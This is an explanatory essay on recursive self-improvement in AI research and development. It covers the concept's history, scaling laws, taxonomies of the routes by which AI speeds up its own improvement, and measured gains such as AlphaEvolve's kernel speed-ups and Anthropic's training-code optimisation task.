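# Recursive self-improvement in AI research and development: its mechanisms, and whether its gains follow scaling laws

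## What makes improvement recursive, and what is a scaling law?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps produce better AI, which then helps more with the next round. The idea is about sixty years old and was speculation for most of that time. It became a practical matter when companies began using language models (programs trained to predict text and then to carry out tasks) to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next models. Progress could speed up without more people or computers if each gain makes the next one easier, but the effect fades if research gets harder faster than the AI gets better.

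In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed that researchers look for "recursive improvement scaling laws", formulas that would predict from the first data points of a recursive improvement process how far it will run and where it will level off. Whether anyone could write such a formula depends a good deal on what "recursive" and "scaling law" mean.

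### When improvement is recursive

Suppose a company that trains language models uses one of them, model 1, to make its training code run faster, and model 1 finds a change that cuts the cost of a training run by a tenth. If model 1 keeps working for a year and finds a further saving every month, the code improves repeatedly, but model 1 stays the same and will probably find less as the easy savings run out. The process becomes recursive when the company spends the savings on training a better model 2, gives it the same job, and model 2 finds savings that model 1 would have missed or found later.

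Recursive improvement does not necessarily speed up. Suppose model 2 is five per cent better at finding savings, but the remaining savings are ten per cent harder to find. If this pattern continues, progress slows with every round even though the improvement is recursive.

The argument that such a loop could run away goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". But even if every machine can design a better successor, that does not settle whether successors arrive sooner or improve by more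 each time. Gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never stop, yet their total never exceeds one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the term RSI, later treated Good's thesis as a question about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put numbers on the loop. One of his milestones was a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement, and he recorded two failures to build one: Newell and Simon had not got their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Lenat's program Eurisko, successful in several other areas, had not devised good rules of thumb for itself. His model begins later, when machines can do the work of computer scientists. In slightly changed notation, let c be the size of the computer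 science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both set to 1 at the start. Let s be the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = s · x  and  d(ln x)/dt = k · c

In Solomonoff's model, money buys machine researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. The cost of computing falls at a percentage rate proportional to the total number of researchers, human and machine. Solomonoff chose the constant k so that a community of size 1 halves the cost every four years, roughly the pace of his day, and a community of size 2 halves it every two years. Under these equations, computing per dollar, c, becomes infinite after a finite time. If a year's spending buys, at the starting price, machines equivalent to a tenth of the human community, this takes about eleven years. With ten times the spending it takes under five years,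 and with a tenth of the spending a little over twenty-one.

Solomonoff wrote that an infinite result usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. The second equation is doubtful because it holds c constant. Computing then gets cheaper at the same percentage rate forever, so the model does not allow for discoveries becoming harder. Much of the later dispute about RSI concerns that assumption.

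### RSI, automation, acceleration and explosion

Writers use the term RSI inconsistently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says does not exist yet. Genewein and colleagues use it for any process in which AI assists its own research and development and the improved AI then assists more. By their definition, weak loops are already running, such as the automatic tuning of training settings. The wider definition is more useful in a search for scaling laws, because fitting a law requires data and only partial loops have produced any.

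Because of this confusion, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses narrower terms. R&D automatability means that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost, though people might still hold the jobs because of slow adoption or regulation. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. An intelligence explosion, in the paper's strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

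Good went straight from the first of these conditions to the last. But a company could hand all of its research to AI and still slow down, if every round of savings took twice the effort of the round before. It could also accelerate without full automation. For example, a fixed staff with a fixed stock of chips might raise efficiency by 50 per cent one year and 70 per cent the next because its AI tools had improved. Acceleration doesn't have to end in an explosion either. Exponential growth has a constant rate and stays finite on every date. Solomonoff's infinity comes from hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises steeply with the quantity that is growing. Some quantities grow at an ever-increasing rate without reaching infinity on any date, such as one whose logarithm grows exponentially. Acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which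 AI speeds up one part of the work until some other part holds everything back.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Its training starts with pretraining, which adjusts a large neural network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the network predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection of mostly human writing. Further training uses examples of how to follow instructions, as well as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that scored well. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute use over the past year. The parameters stay fixed after training, but users can still get better results by letting the model reason for longer or giving it tools.

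Two inputs go into the model itself: data and training compute, which is the computing power used for the final training run. Three others go into working out how to train it: human researchers, experimental compute for trial runs, and inference compute, which here means the computing power that runs AI systems while they do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, that in 2024 final training runs used about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute and experimental work used the other 90. They found no data on the share of spending that goes to inference compute.

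The division matters because more of one input may not make up for a shortage of another. Model 2 might propose a hundred changes to the training code in an hour, but the company would still need computers to test them. If research needs ideas and trial runs in a fixed proportion, better ideas soon stop helping unless the company can also run more trials. The limit is less strict if a cleverer researcher, human or artificial, needs fewer trials.

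### Measuring efficiency and capability

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of last year's compute, A has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, in predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

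Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A, so tripling efficiency counts as much as tripling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows roughly tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, then round down. Multiplying by A assumes that a better algorithm improves efficiency by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this assumption, with larger efficiency gains at frontier scale than at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the problem as a weakness in their own simple model.

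The strength of a loop depends on its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. If output is the square root of input, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the input raises the output by 41 per cent. Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose one per cent more efficient training yields a model that is 0.5 per cent more capable, and one per cent more capability speeds up the discovery of efficiency savings by 0.8 per cent. A one per cent gain in efficiency then speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent. The product of the elasticities around the whole loop is the loop gain. If it exceeds one after accounting for the growing difficulty of the research, the loop accelerates by itself.

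Capability is harder to measure than any of this. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, is informative only for a while, because early models all score near zero and a few years later the best all score near full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since different models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a statistical fit can estimate each benchmark's difficulty and a single score for each model together. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. However, the points have no natural unit, and the index alone is not enough to determine whether a ten-point rise today is as big an improvement as a ten-point rise two years ago.

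METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a more tangible measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model takes. Anthropic gives a time horizon of about four minutes for its Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what its tasks can measure. Such limits make a plateau harder to detect, because a chart can look much the same when a test has reached its limit as when the technology has stopped improving.

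### An ordinary scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a result from the amount of an input, usually as a power of that input. The standard example in AI comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and bears the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to check their conclusions:

loss = ℓ₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant ℓ₀ is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because language is never wholly predictable. The other two terms are the error added by having a finite model and finite text. The published exponents were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of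 the first term, and doubling the text removes a little less than a fifth of the second. When text is plentiful, plotting the loss above ℓ₀ against N, both on logarithmic scales, gives a straight line sloping down.

To fit the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on different amounts of text and recorded each model's final loss. They then used a numerical search to find the five constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the recorded ones.

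A close fit is weak evidence, because a formula with five adjustable constants can fit many curves. The better test is to fit the constants on small runs, then compare the loss they predict for a large run left out of the fit with its actual loss. Hoffmann and colleagues did something close to this. Their analysis implied that the large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on, so they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. This tested the recommended balance between model size and text more than the predicted loss, but Chinchilla was more than four times the size of the largest model in the fit.

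Genewein and colleagues judge that such extrapolations have worked remarkably well for larger models of the same family, but they cite settings in which simple laws failed. The formula covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning, which takes a growing share of the compute, remain largely unpublished.

### What a law for a loop would have to do

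Genewein and colleagues call for a curve, fitted to early observations of self-improvement, that would predict when a present trend will flatten and at what level of performance. They want a separate curve for each mechanism by which AI helps, whether better algorithms, training data or cooperation among many AI agents, and measurements of how much each contributes now. They do not supply a formula. They write that, of the four pathways towards superintelligence in their report, only the scaling of compute, models and data currently has a historical record from which to extrapolate.

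A more basic problem than the shortage of data is that a loop produces a single history, in which each point depends on the one before. In the Chinchilla experiments, the researchers chose N and D for 400 separate runs, and the loss of one run had no effect on the size of the next. In a loop, the savings from model 1 go into building model 2, and model 2's ability determines how fast the next savings arrive, so researchers don't choose the values on the horizontal axis. Errors therefore compound. If one forecaster expects gains of 10 per cent a round and another expects 12, their forecasts will barely differ at first, but after twenty rounds one expects a 6.7-fold improvement and the other a 9.6-fold one.

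Outside inputs have grown too. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Faster progress in those years might be due more to the extra people and chips than to any loop. Separating the two would take an experiment that holds staff and compute fixed and changes only the quality of the AI assistant. The company could do this on a small scale by giving model 1 and model 2 the same code, machines and month, and comparing what they find. Such an experiment is much harder to arrange for a whole frontier laboratory. Later rounds of the same loop are the natural data for testing a forecast, but they arrive only after the staff, chips and models have all changed.

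## By which routes can AI speed up the making of better AI?

A company can use model 1 to help build model 2 in several ways. Model 1 can speed up the training code, write exercises for model 2 to practise on, or help engineers lay out a new chip. Revenue from model 1 can also pay for the chips. These gains reach the next model after different delays and stop for different reasons, so a curve that fits one of them may be useless for another. Researchers who want separate curves must first decide which gains belong together, and they have grouped them in several ways.

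### Code, data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues take their three mechanisms from human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes the instructions for building an AI system, such as its code, its network architecture and, because they use the term broadly, the designs of its chips. These instructions determine how capable the system could become with the best possible data and enough compute. People have never been able to edit their own genes at will, but an AI system's code is easy to change, so this mechanism could matter much more for AI than it has for human intelligence since *Homo sapiens* emerged.

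"Memetic" improvement comes from data that makes it unnecessary to repeat the same thinking. A proof, a software tool or a saved note can be added to the next model's training data, or to the text given to a model already in use. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, improved this way by learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed.

"Cooperative" improvement comes from division of labour. Specialists use fewer resources for the same work, and the group uses the freed resources to add members and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even with every earlier textbook.

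The scheme separates what a system could become from what it has learned, which suggests an experiment that changes the data while keeping the code fixed, or the reverse. In practice, the two categories can overlap. A software tool counts as memetic and the system's own code counts as genetic, so a tool that an agent writes and then builds into its scaffold (the program around the model) belongs to both.

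Some research systems work on several parts of AI development at once. ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs its own experiments to search for better training data, architectures and learning algorithms. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that a change ASI-Evolve made to one network component gained 0.97 points on a benchmark, against 0.34 for a human design. These figures compare the size of the gains, not the time taken, although the article calls the result nearly three times faster. People supplied the system's initial aims and core ideas.

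### What other classifications separate

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what the system improves. It puts 393 under behaviour during use, 340 under training on self-generated data or rewards, 318 under the evaluator that defines "better", and 139 under AI research itself. The other 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. It also sorts the papers into three groups by who or what validates an improvement. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal judges the changes and people audit the results. In the third, the system validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers fall into the second group.

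Giving the evaluator its own category is useful because a model that learns from its own answers needs a signal of which ones are good. Chen and colleagues found that demonstrated gains were stronger where this signal was more reliable, with formal proof checkers ranked highest and a model's assessment of its own work lowest. But, as they acknowledge, a system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research method occupies three unconnected cells in their grid. A scaling law for recursive self-improvement would have to describe how those improvements are linked. The paper counts are also a poor guide to which route matters most, since frontier companies publish only part of what they do.

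Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, look more closely at how a method works. In slightly changed notation, one round of improvement is

S_next = K(S, F(P(S)))

Here S is the current system, consisting of its language models and the scaffold around them. P proposes a changed version, F attaches feedback to it, and K decides what to keep. Nine design choices fill in the details:

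- what the method modifies;
- who forms the change, and which earlier versions it builds on;
- whether improvement happens before or during use, how often, and how widely the lessons should apply;
- where the feedback comes from, what form it takes, and which rule admits a change.

These choices separate methods that a broader category would group together. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine both rewrite an agent's code, but the Darwin version derives each new agent from one parent, while the Mendel version also learns from an agent in another line of descent. Most of what the nine choices leave out is economic. S does not include chips or money, and the choices cover how often a method updates the system but not what an update costs or how long the update takes to help build a better model.

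*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and others, divides AI self-improvement into five levels. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI system at the lowest level carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself, later works out what new information or experience it needs, and at the highest level keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves. The paper has not been peer reviewed, as Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes.

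The scale separates degrees of control, but it does not measure gains. A system that follows a fixed human procedure might save a company millions of dollars in training costs, while one that revises its own methods might only get better at a toy problem. The levels are also not always successive stages. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents, places its own loop on the first three levels at once and does not claim the fifth. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses three separate questions instead of levels: how much of the loop runs without people, whether changes persist, and which parts of the system can be changed.

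*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) introduces a taxonomy of RSI-related activity from RAND, an American policy research institute. It distinguishes writing code, most of which AI now produces at several frontier companies, from setting a research agenda or designing a successor, which no disclosed system does. The taxonomy doesn't measure how much each activity speeds up progress. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the share of work AI has taken over, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

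### Seven routes

When looking for scaling laws, it makes most sense to divide the routes by what researchers could measure separately. The return times below are rough estimates based on the steps involved.

| Route | What changes | What judges the change | Time until the gain returns | Main limits | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Architecture, training method or training code | Speed tests and trial training runs | Days for faster code; months for a method that needs a new model | Cost of trials; gains that fail to carry over to large runs | Training compute needed to reach a fixed score |
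| Scaffolds | Prompts, tools, memory and control code around a fixed model | Tests on tasks, ideally unseen ones | Hours to weeks | Ability of the model inside; overfitting to the tests | Score on unseen tasks at equal running cost |
| Experiments | Choice, running and analysis of trials | Results, then repeats at larger scale | Days to months | Experimental compute and waiting time | Confirmed findings per unit of experimental compute |
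| Data | Training examples, exercises and simulated environments | Answer checkers, models or people; then the trained model's scores | Weeks to months | Errors the checker misses; loss of variety | Capability gained at equal training compute |
| Cooperation | Roles, communication and allocation of work | The group's output at a fixed total cost | Hours for new roles; months for new specialist models | Coordination costs; agents too much alike | Output of specialists against generalists at equal cost |
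| Chips | Circuits and their layout | Simulation, then tests of the finished chip | Years | Manufacturing, memory and links between chips | Useful training work per dollar |
| Revenue | The budget for compute and staff | Customers and investors | Months to years; sooner if investors pay in advance | Demand, falling prices, supply of chips and power | Extra revenue from a more capable model, and the share that buys compute |

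Algorithms, scaffolds and chips are mostly genetic in Genewein and colleagues' sense, and data is memetic. Experiments serve all the other technical routes, but they have their own row because a company can get better at choosing and running them without changing the models it is studying. Genewein and colleagues treat revenue as part of the economics of scaling, not as a mechanism of self-improvement.

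### Cooperation among agents

In cooperative improvement, agents divide their work more efficiently, which frees compute to run more agents. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 agents that all do the same general research job. It reorganises them so that some only write code and others only check results, and the same work now takes a tenth less compute. The company can then run 111 agents on the original amount of compute. If the larger group has room for a new speciality that saves another tenth, the company can run 123. If it had only bought 11 more agents, its output would have risen just once.

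Communication could easily use more resources than specialisation saves unless the company limits which agents exchange messages. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs, and a group of 123 has 7,503. The savings may also be small. Specialisation helps people largely because a trade takes years to learn and nobody can learn them all, whereas copies of one model already share everything they learned in training. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, such as a different prompt for the same model. The gains from using many agents often come from working in parallel instead.

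Cooperation looks more promising if the specialists really differ from one another. A small model trained only to check code might cost much less to run than a general one, and several agents together can keep track of more material than fits in one model's context window. AI agents can also exchange information much faster than people, so one agent might directly coordinate thousands of others, where a human organisation needs layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether this route will be major or minor.

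A fair test would give equal compute to three groups of agents: generalists working alone, generalists who communicate, and specialists who communicate. If the specialists did better than the communicating generalists, the difference would be due to specialisation. To test whether the process is recursive, researchers would then use the saved compute to run a larger group and check whether the next reorganisation saved as much as the first. Existing studies of how output changes with the number of agents mostly enlarge the group only once, so they do not show whether the savings continue.

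Zhou and colleagues describe KSI, a method in which agents discuss and refine a shared knowledge base over repeated attempts at a task. If the group improves, it would be difficult to tell how much of the gain comes from better cooperation and how much from a better knowledge base.

### AI-assisted chip design

Better chips reduce the cost of training runs, experiments and automated researchers, but this is the slowest of the technical routes. Engineers first describe what a circuit should do, then translate the description into components, arrange and connect them on the chip, and check the design in simulation. A factory then has to make the chip, and data centres have to install it. AI can help with the design, but Genewein and colleagues note that work requiring physical manipulation, such as manufacturing, cannot speed up without limit and will slow recursive self-improvement.

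Suppose a new generation of chips takes 36 months: 18 for design and 18 for manufacturing and installation. If AI halves the design time, the next generation arrives after 27 months. Even if design took no time, the other 18 months would remain, so new generations could arrive at most twice as often.

AI might also make each generation of chips better, but improving one part of a chip has a limited effect on the whole. As models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or between chips, can take up most of the running time. If a training job spends 60 hours moving data and 40 hours on arithmetic, doubling the speed of the arithmetic cuts the total only from 100 hours to 80.

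The best-known claim for AI in chip design concerns layout. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to place a chip's large components, mostly blocks of memory, one after another. The reward was the layout's estimated quality, based on wire length, wire crowding and component density. They reported that the method produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as human engineers' in power use, speed and area, and that Google had used it for its next AI chip.

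Other chip designers disputed this. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego (2023), reconstructed parts of the method that Google had not released and compared the method with other programs. Commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, usually did as well or better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the comparison was unfair because the San Diego group had skipped pretraining on earlier layouts, used much less compute and stopped training too soon. However, the group could not have repeated Google's pretraining, because the chip designs Google used for it are confidential.

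Pretraining is also the part of the dispute that matters most for RSI, because the program's gains could accumulate only if experience with earlier chips makes it better at later ones. Google has continued to use the method, now called AlphaChip, for later generations of its AI chips, which is decent evidence that its engineers find the layouts good enough to manufacture. It does not establish how much better the layouts are than the best alternative.

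Genewein and colleagues also mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs and has optimised circuits in production chips. Neither case is enough to estimate a loop gain, which would require knowing how much cheaper the finished chips made AI training and how much the resulting models improved the next chip.

### Revenue that buys compute

A more capable AI model can attract more customers, whose payments pay for more chips and researchers to build the next one. Solomonoff's 1985 mathematical model took yearly spending on artificial researchers as given, but in this revenue loop, AI's earnings help determine that spending.

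This loop can run even if AI does no research. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, and doubling the compute raises revenue by only half. If the compute budget has just doubled, it rises by 50 per cent the next year, then by 27 per cent, then by 15, and levels off at about 5.3 times its level before the doubling. If doubling the compute also doubled revenue, the budget could keep doubling every year.

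Falling hardware costs can make such a fading loop look self-sustaining to anyone who sees only the company's compute. If the computing power a dollar buys also grows 1.5-fold a year, the same company's compute eventually grows about 2.7-fold a year, although its revenue loop alone would have levelled off.

Competition weakens the link between capability and revenue. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year since 2023 by one estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, and 13-fold on average by another. When the price of a service falls tenfold, a company has to sell ten times as much of it to earn the same revenue, or offer something new. Cheaper services may attract many more users, but serving them takes chips that the company could have used for research.

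Investors complicate the timing because they often pay before revenue arrives. When they expect a model to be profitable, a company can buy chips before it has any customers. According to CNA, the Chinese company Z.ai planned to spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system". But funding can stop while the technology is still improving if investors lose confidence, and a formula fitted to years of generous investment would not account for that.

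Whether this route counts as part of the loop depends on whether the loop includes only the research department or the whole company. A larger compute budget is an outside input to the department, but the company may fund it from its AI revenue. Growth that depends on buying more chips would not count as self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' sense.

### Why one law may not fit every route

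The delay between a gain in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity affects how soon a loop's behaviour becomes visible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats this delay separately from the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of the research. If each round of a loop brings a gain 10 per cent larger than the one before, the gain is about three times as large after twelve rounds. That takes a year if each round lasts a month, but 36 years if each round has to wait three years for a new generation of chips.

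The routes also have different ceilings. If better scaffolds can at most double a company's research output, and each month's work closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap, output after a year will be 1.99 times its starting level. A researcher who fitted a formula to those twelve months would reasonably predict a plateau at twice the starting level. But if the company had also used AI to design a chip that doubles output again when it arrives in the third year, its total output would then be twice the forecast.

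The ceiling on a scaffold's gains may also move when the company replaces the model. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 distinction between weak RSI, which improves performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and inevitably meets diminishing returns, and strong RSI, which improves the ability to improve. A scaffold around an unchanging model is a fairly clear case of a fixed framework. With a new model, tools that were useless before may start to work, and the old curve no longer predicts where the gains stop. Predicting the gains might then require a new curve for every model, or a formula that includes the model's ability.

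The routes also differ in how much evidence they produce. A team can test hundreds of scaffold changes in the time it takes to make one new chip, and can repeat the tests with different models. The chip and revenue routes produce only a few observations in a decade. Early data on RSI will therefore come mostly from the fast routes, even if the slow ones eventually contribute more.

Adding up separate curves for each route would not forecast the whole loop, even if each curve were accurate, because progress on one route affects the others. Cheaper chips allow more trial runs, which can find better algorithms, which get more out of the same budget. A forecast would also need to account for the strength of these links, and a test that changes one route while holding the others fixed cannot measure it.

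## How does AI find better algorithms, and how much do they gain?

The search for better algorithms has produced some of the clearest measurements among the fast routes. A computer can often time a piece of code in seconds or minutes, so an AI system can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that help. The best-documented system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 and has used on the code that trains its own models.

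### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote short functions and a separate program scored them. FunSearch could change only one Python function, at most 10 to 20 lines long. Its tests had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, and it needed millions of samples from the model. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), AlphaEvolve edits whole files in any programming language, can spend hours testing a candidate, and needs only thousands of samples.

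An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts that it may change, and writes a scoring function. The search then repeats five steps:

1. AlphaEvolve takes one earlier program from its store, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the engineer has supplied.
3. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
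4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the scoring function on the new program.
5. It adds the new program and its scores to the store.

In the first step, AlphaEvolve selects better-performing programs to build on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper that applies the system to mathematics, compares this process to natural selection. The store also preserves a variety of programs so that the search does not only refine one early success. To save compute, a new program must pass small, quick tests before it is run on more demanding ones.

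The scoring function makes the method reliable because mistaken suggestions from the language model score badly. It also limits the method to problems whose solutions a computer can score. People still choose the problem and decide what counts as a better solution.

For RSI, it matters whether a better language model makes the search better. When Novikov and colleagues replaced their usual pair of models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, with a single small model, the results on a mathematical problem got clearly worse. They also got worse when every prompt started from the same initial program, without the store of earlier attempts. A better model 1 would therefore find better algorithms for model 2, but two model settings are far too few to estimate an elasticity.

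### The gains at Google

The gain most relevant to RSI came from speeding up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. It splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size using half of the matrix shapes Google had collected from real use, and the other half was used to test the rule. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and it cut Gemini's overall training time by 1 per cent.

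AlphaEvolve also saved engineering time, though Google's two accounts differ on how much. Novikov and colleagues write that days of automated experiments replaced several months of work, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says they replaced weeks of work.

AlphaEvolve improved how Google's data centres assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that scores how well a job fits each machine. The formula did well in a simulator built on past workloads, and after Google introduced it across its data centres, it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Google gets this benefit every day, but the benefit won't grow unless someone finds a better formula.

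Two other results help the training loop less directly. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by 32 per cent in a model that was already serving users, which reduced the cost of running AI, not of training it. It also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for Google's AI chips, but software used later in the design process found the same saving independently.

A new algorithm can also be only slightly better than the old one. AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, 56 years old, needed 49, so the new one uses about 2 per cent fewer.

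Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the system was announced, describes it as a regular tool in the design of the company's next AI chips. The update also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This gain is far larger than the 1 per cent for Gemini, but the two are hard to compare because the update gives no details of Klarna's starting code. Google's specialists had already tuned Gemini's code, and untuned code has much more room for improvement.

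### Why a faster part barely speeds up the whole

A 23 per cent speed-up became a 1 per cent saving because the kernel accounts for only a small part of Gemini's training time. If a component takes a share s of the running time and becomes k times as fast, then

new time / old time = (1 − s) + s / k

The first term is the time spent on everything else, which does not change. The second is the time the component now needs. Under Amdahl's law, the overall speed-up is the inverse of this sum, so it can never exceed 1 / (1 − s), however large k becomes.

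For the kernel, k is 1.23, so the saving is s × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.187 × s. Since the saving was 1 per cent, s must have been about 5.3 per cent. Google did not publish that share, but it follows from the two figures if the kernel and the rest of the work run one after the other. Even a kernel that took no time would have made training less than 6 per cent faster. A second 23 per cent speed-up would save only about 0.8 per cent, because the kernel would by then take only 4.4 per cent of the time.

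For comparison, Genewein and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise efficiency threefold a year. To reach that through savings of 1 per cent each, a company would need about 110 a year, or roughly two a week. This comparison counts the faster kernel as an algorithmic gain, but the kernel performs the same arithmetic in less time. It therefore raises algorithmic efficiency, A, only if training compute is measured in hours of chip use rather than number of operations.

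### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has measured much larger speed-ups in a test of its own. It gives each new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude can rewrite, run and time the code repeatedly, but the result must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

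The task stayed the same, so the rise from 3x to 52x is good evidence that the newer model is much better at this kind of work. But Anthropic does not report how far a person would get in a week, so the figures do not mean that Claude is thirteen times as good as a skilled researcher.

These results mean even less for the speed of AI progress as a whole. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. By the formula for a single component, the whole program can run 52 times as fast only if the parts Claude left unchanged took at most 1/52 of the original time, or 1.9 per cent. Nearly all the original running time must therefore have been spent in code that could be made faster. A frontier company's main training code probably has much less room for improvement, as the 1 per cent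 saving for Gemini suggests.

The 52x figure also measures the speed of the code, not of the research. In a 100-day project that spends 10 days waiting for such code, a 52-fold speed-up cuts the wait to about five hours. The project still takes a little over 90 days, because the rest of the time goes to choosing experiments, writing them and interpreting the results. Claude can help with that work too, but this test doesn't measure how much. Finally, faster code that passes the same checks produces much the same model sooner, but it isn't a new training method that gets more capability out of each operation.

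### Architectures, optimisers and training recipes

Better methods could contribute more than faster code, but they are harder to judge. An engineer can time a new kernel immediately, whereas a new architecture must be trained before anyone knows whether it is better. AI systems therefore usually search with small models, and the value of their findings depends on whether they still work in large ones.

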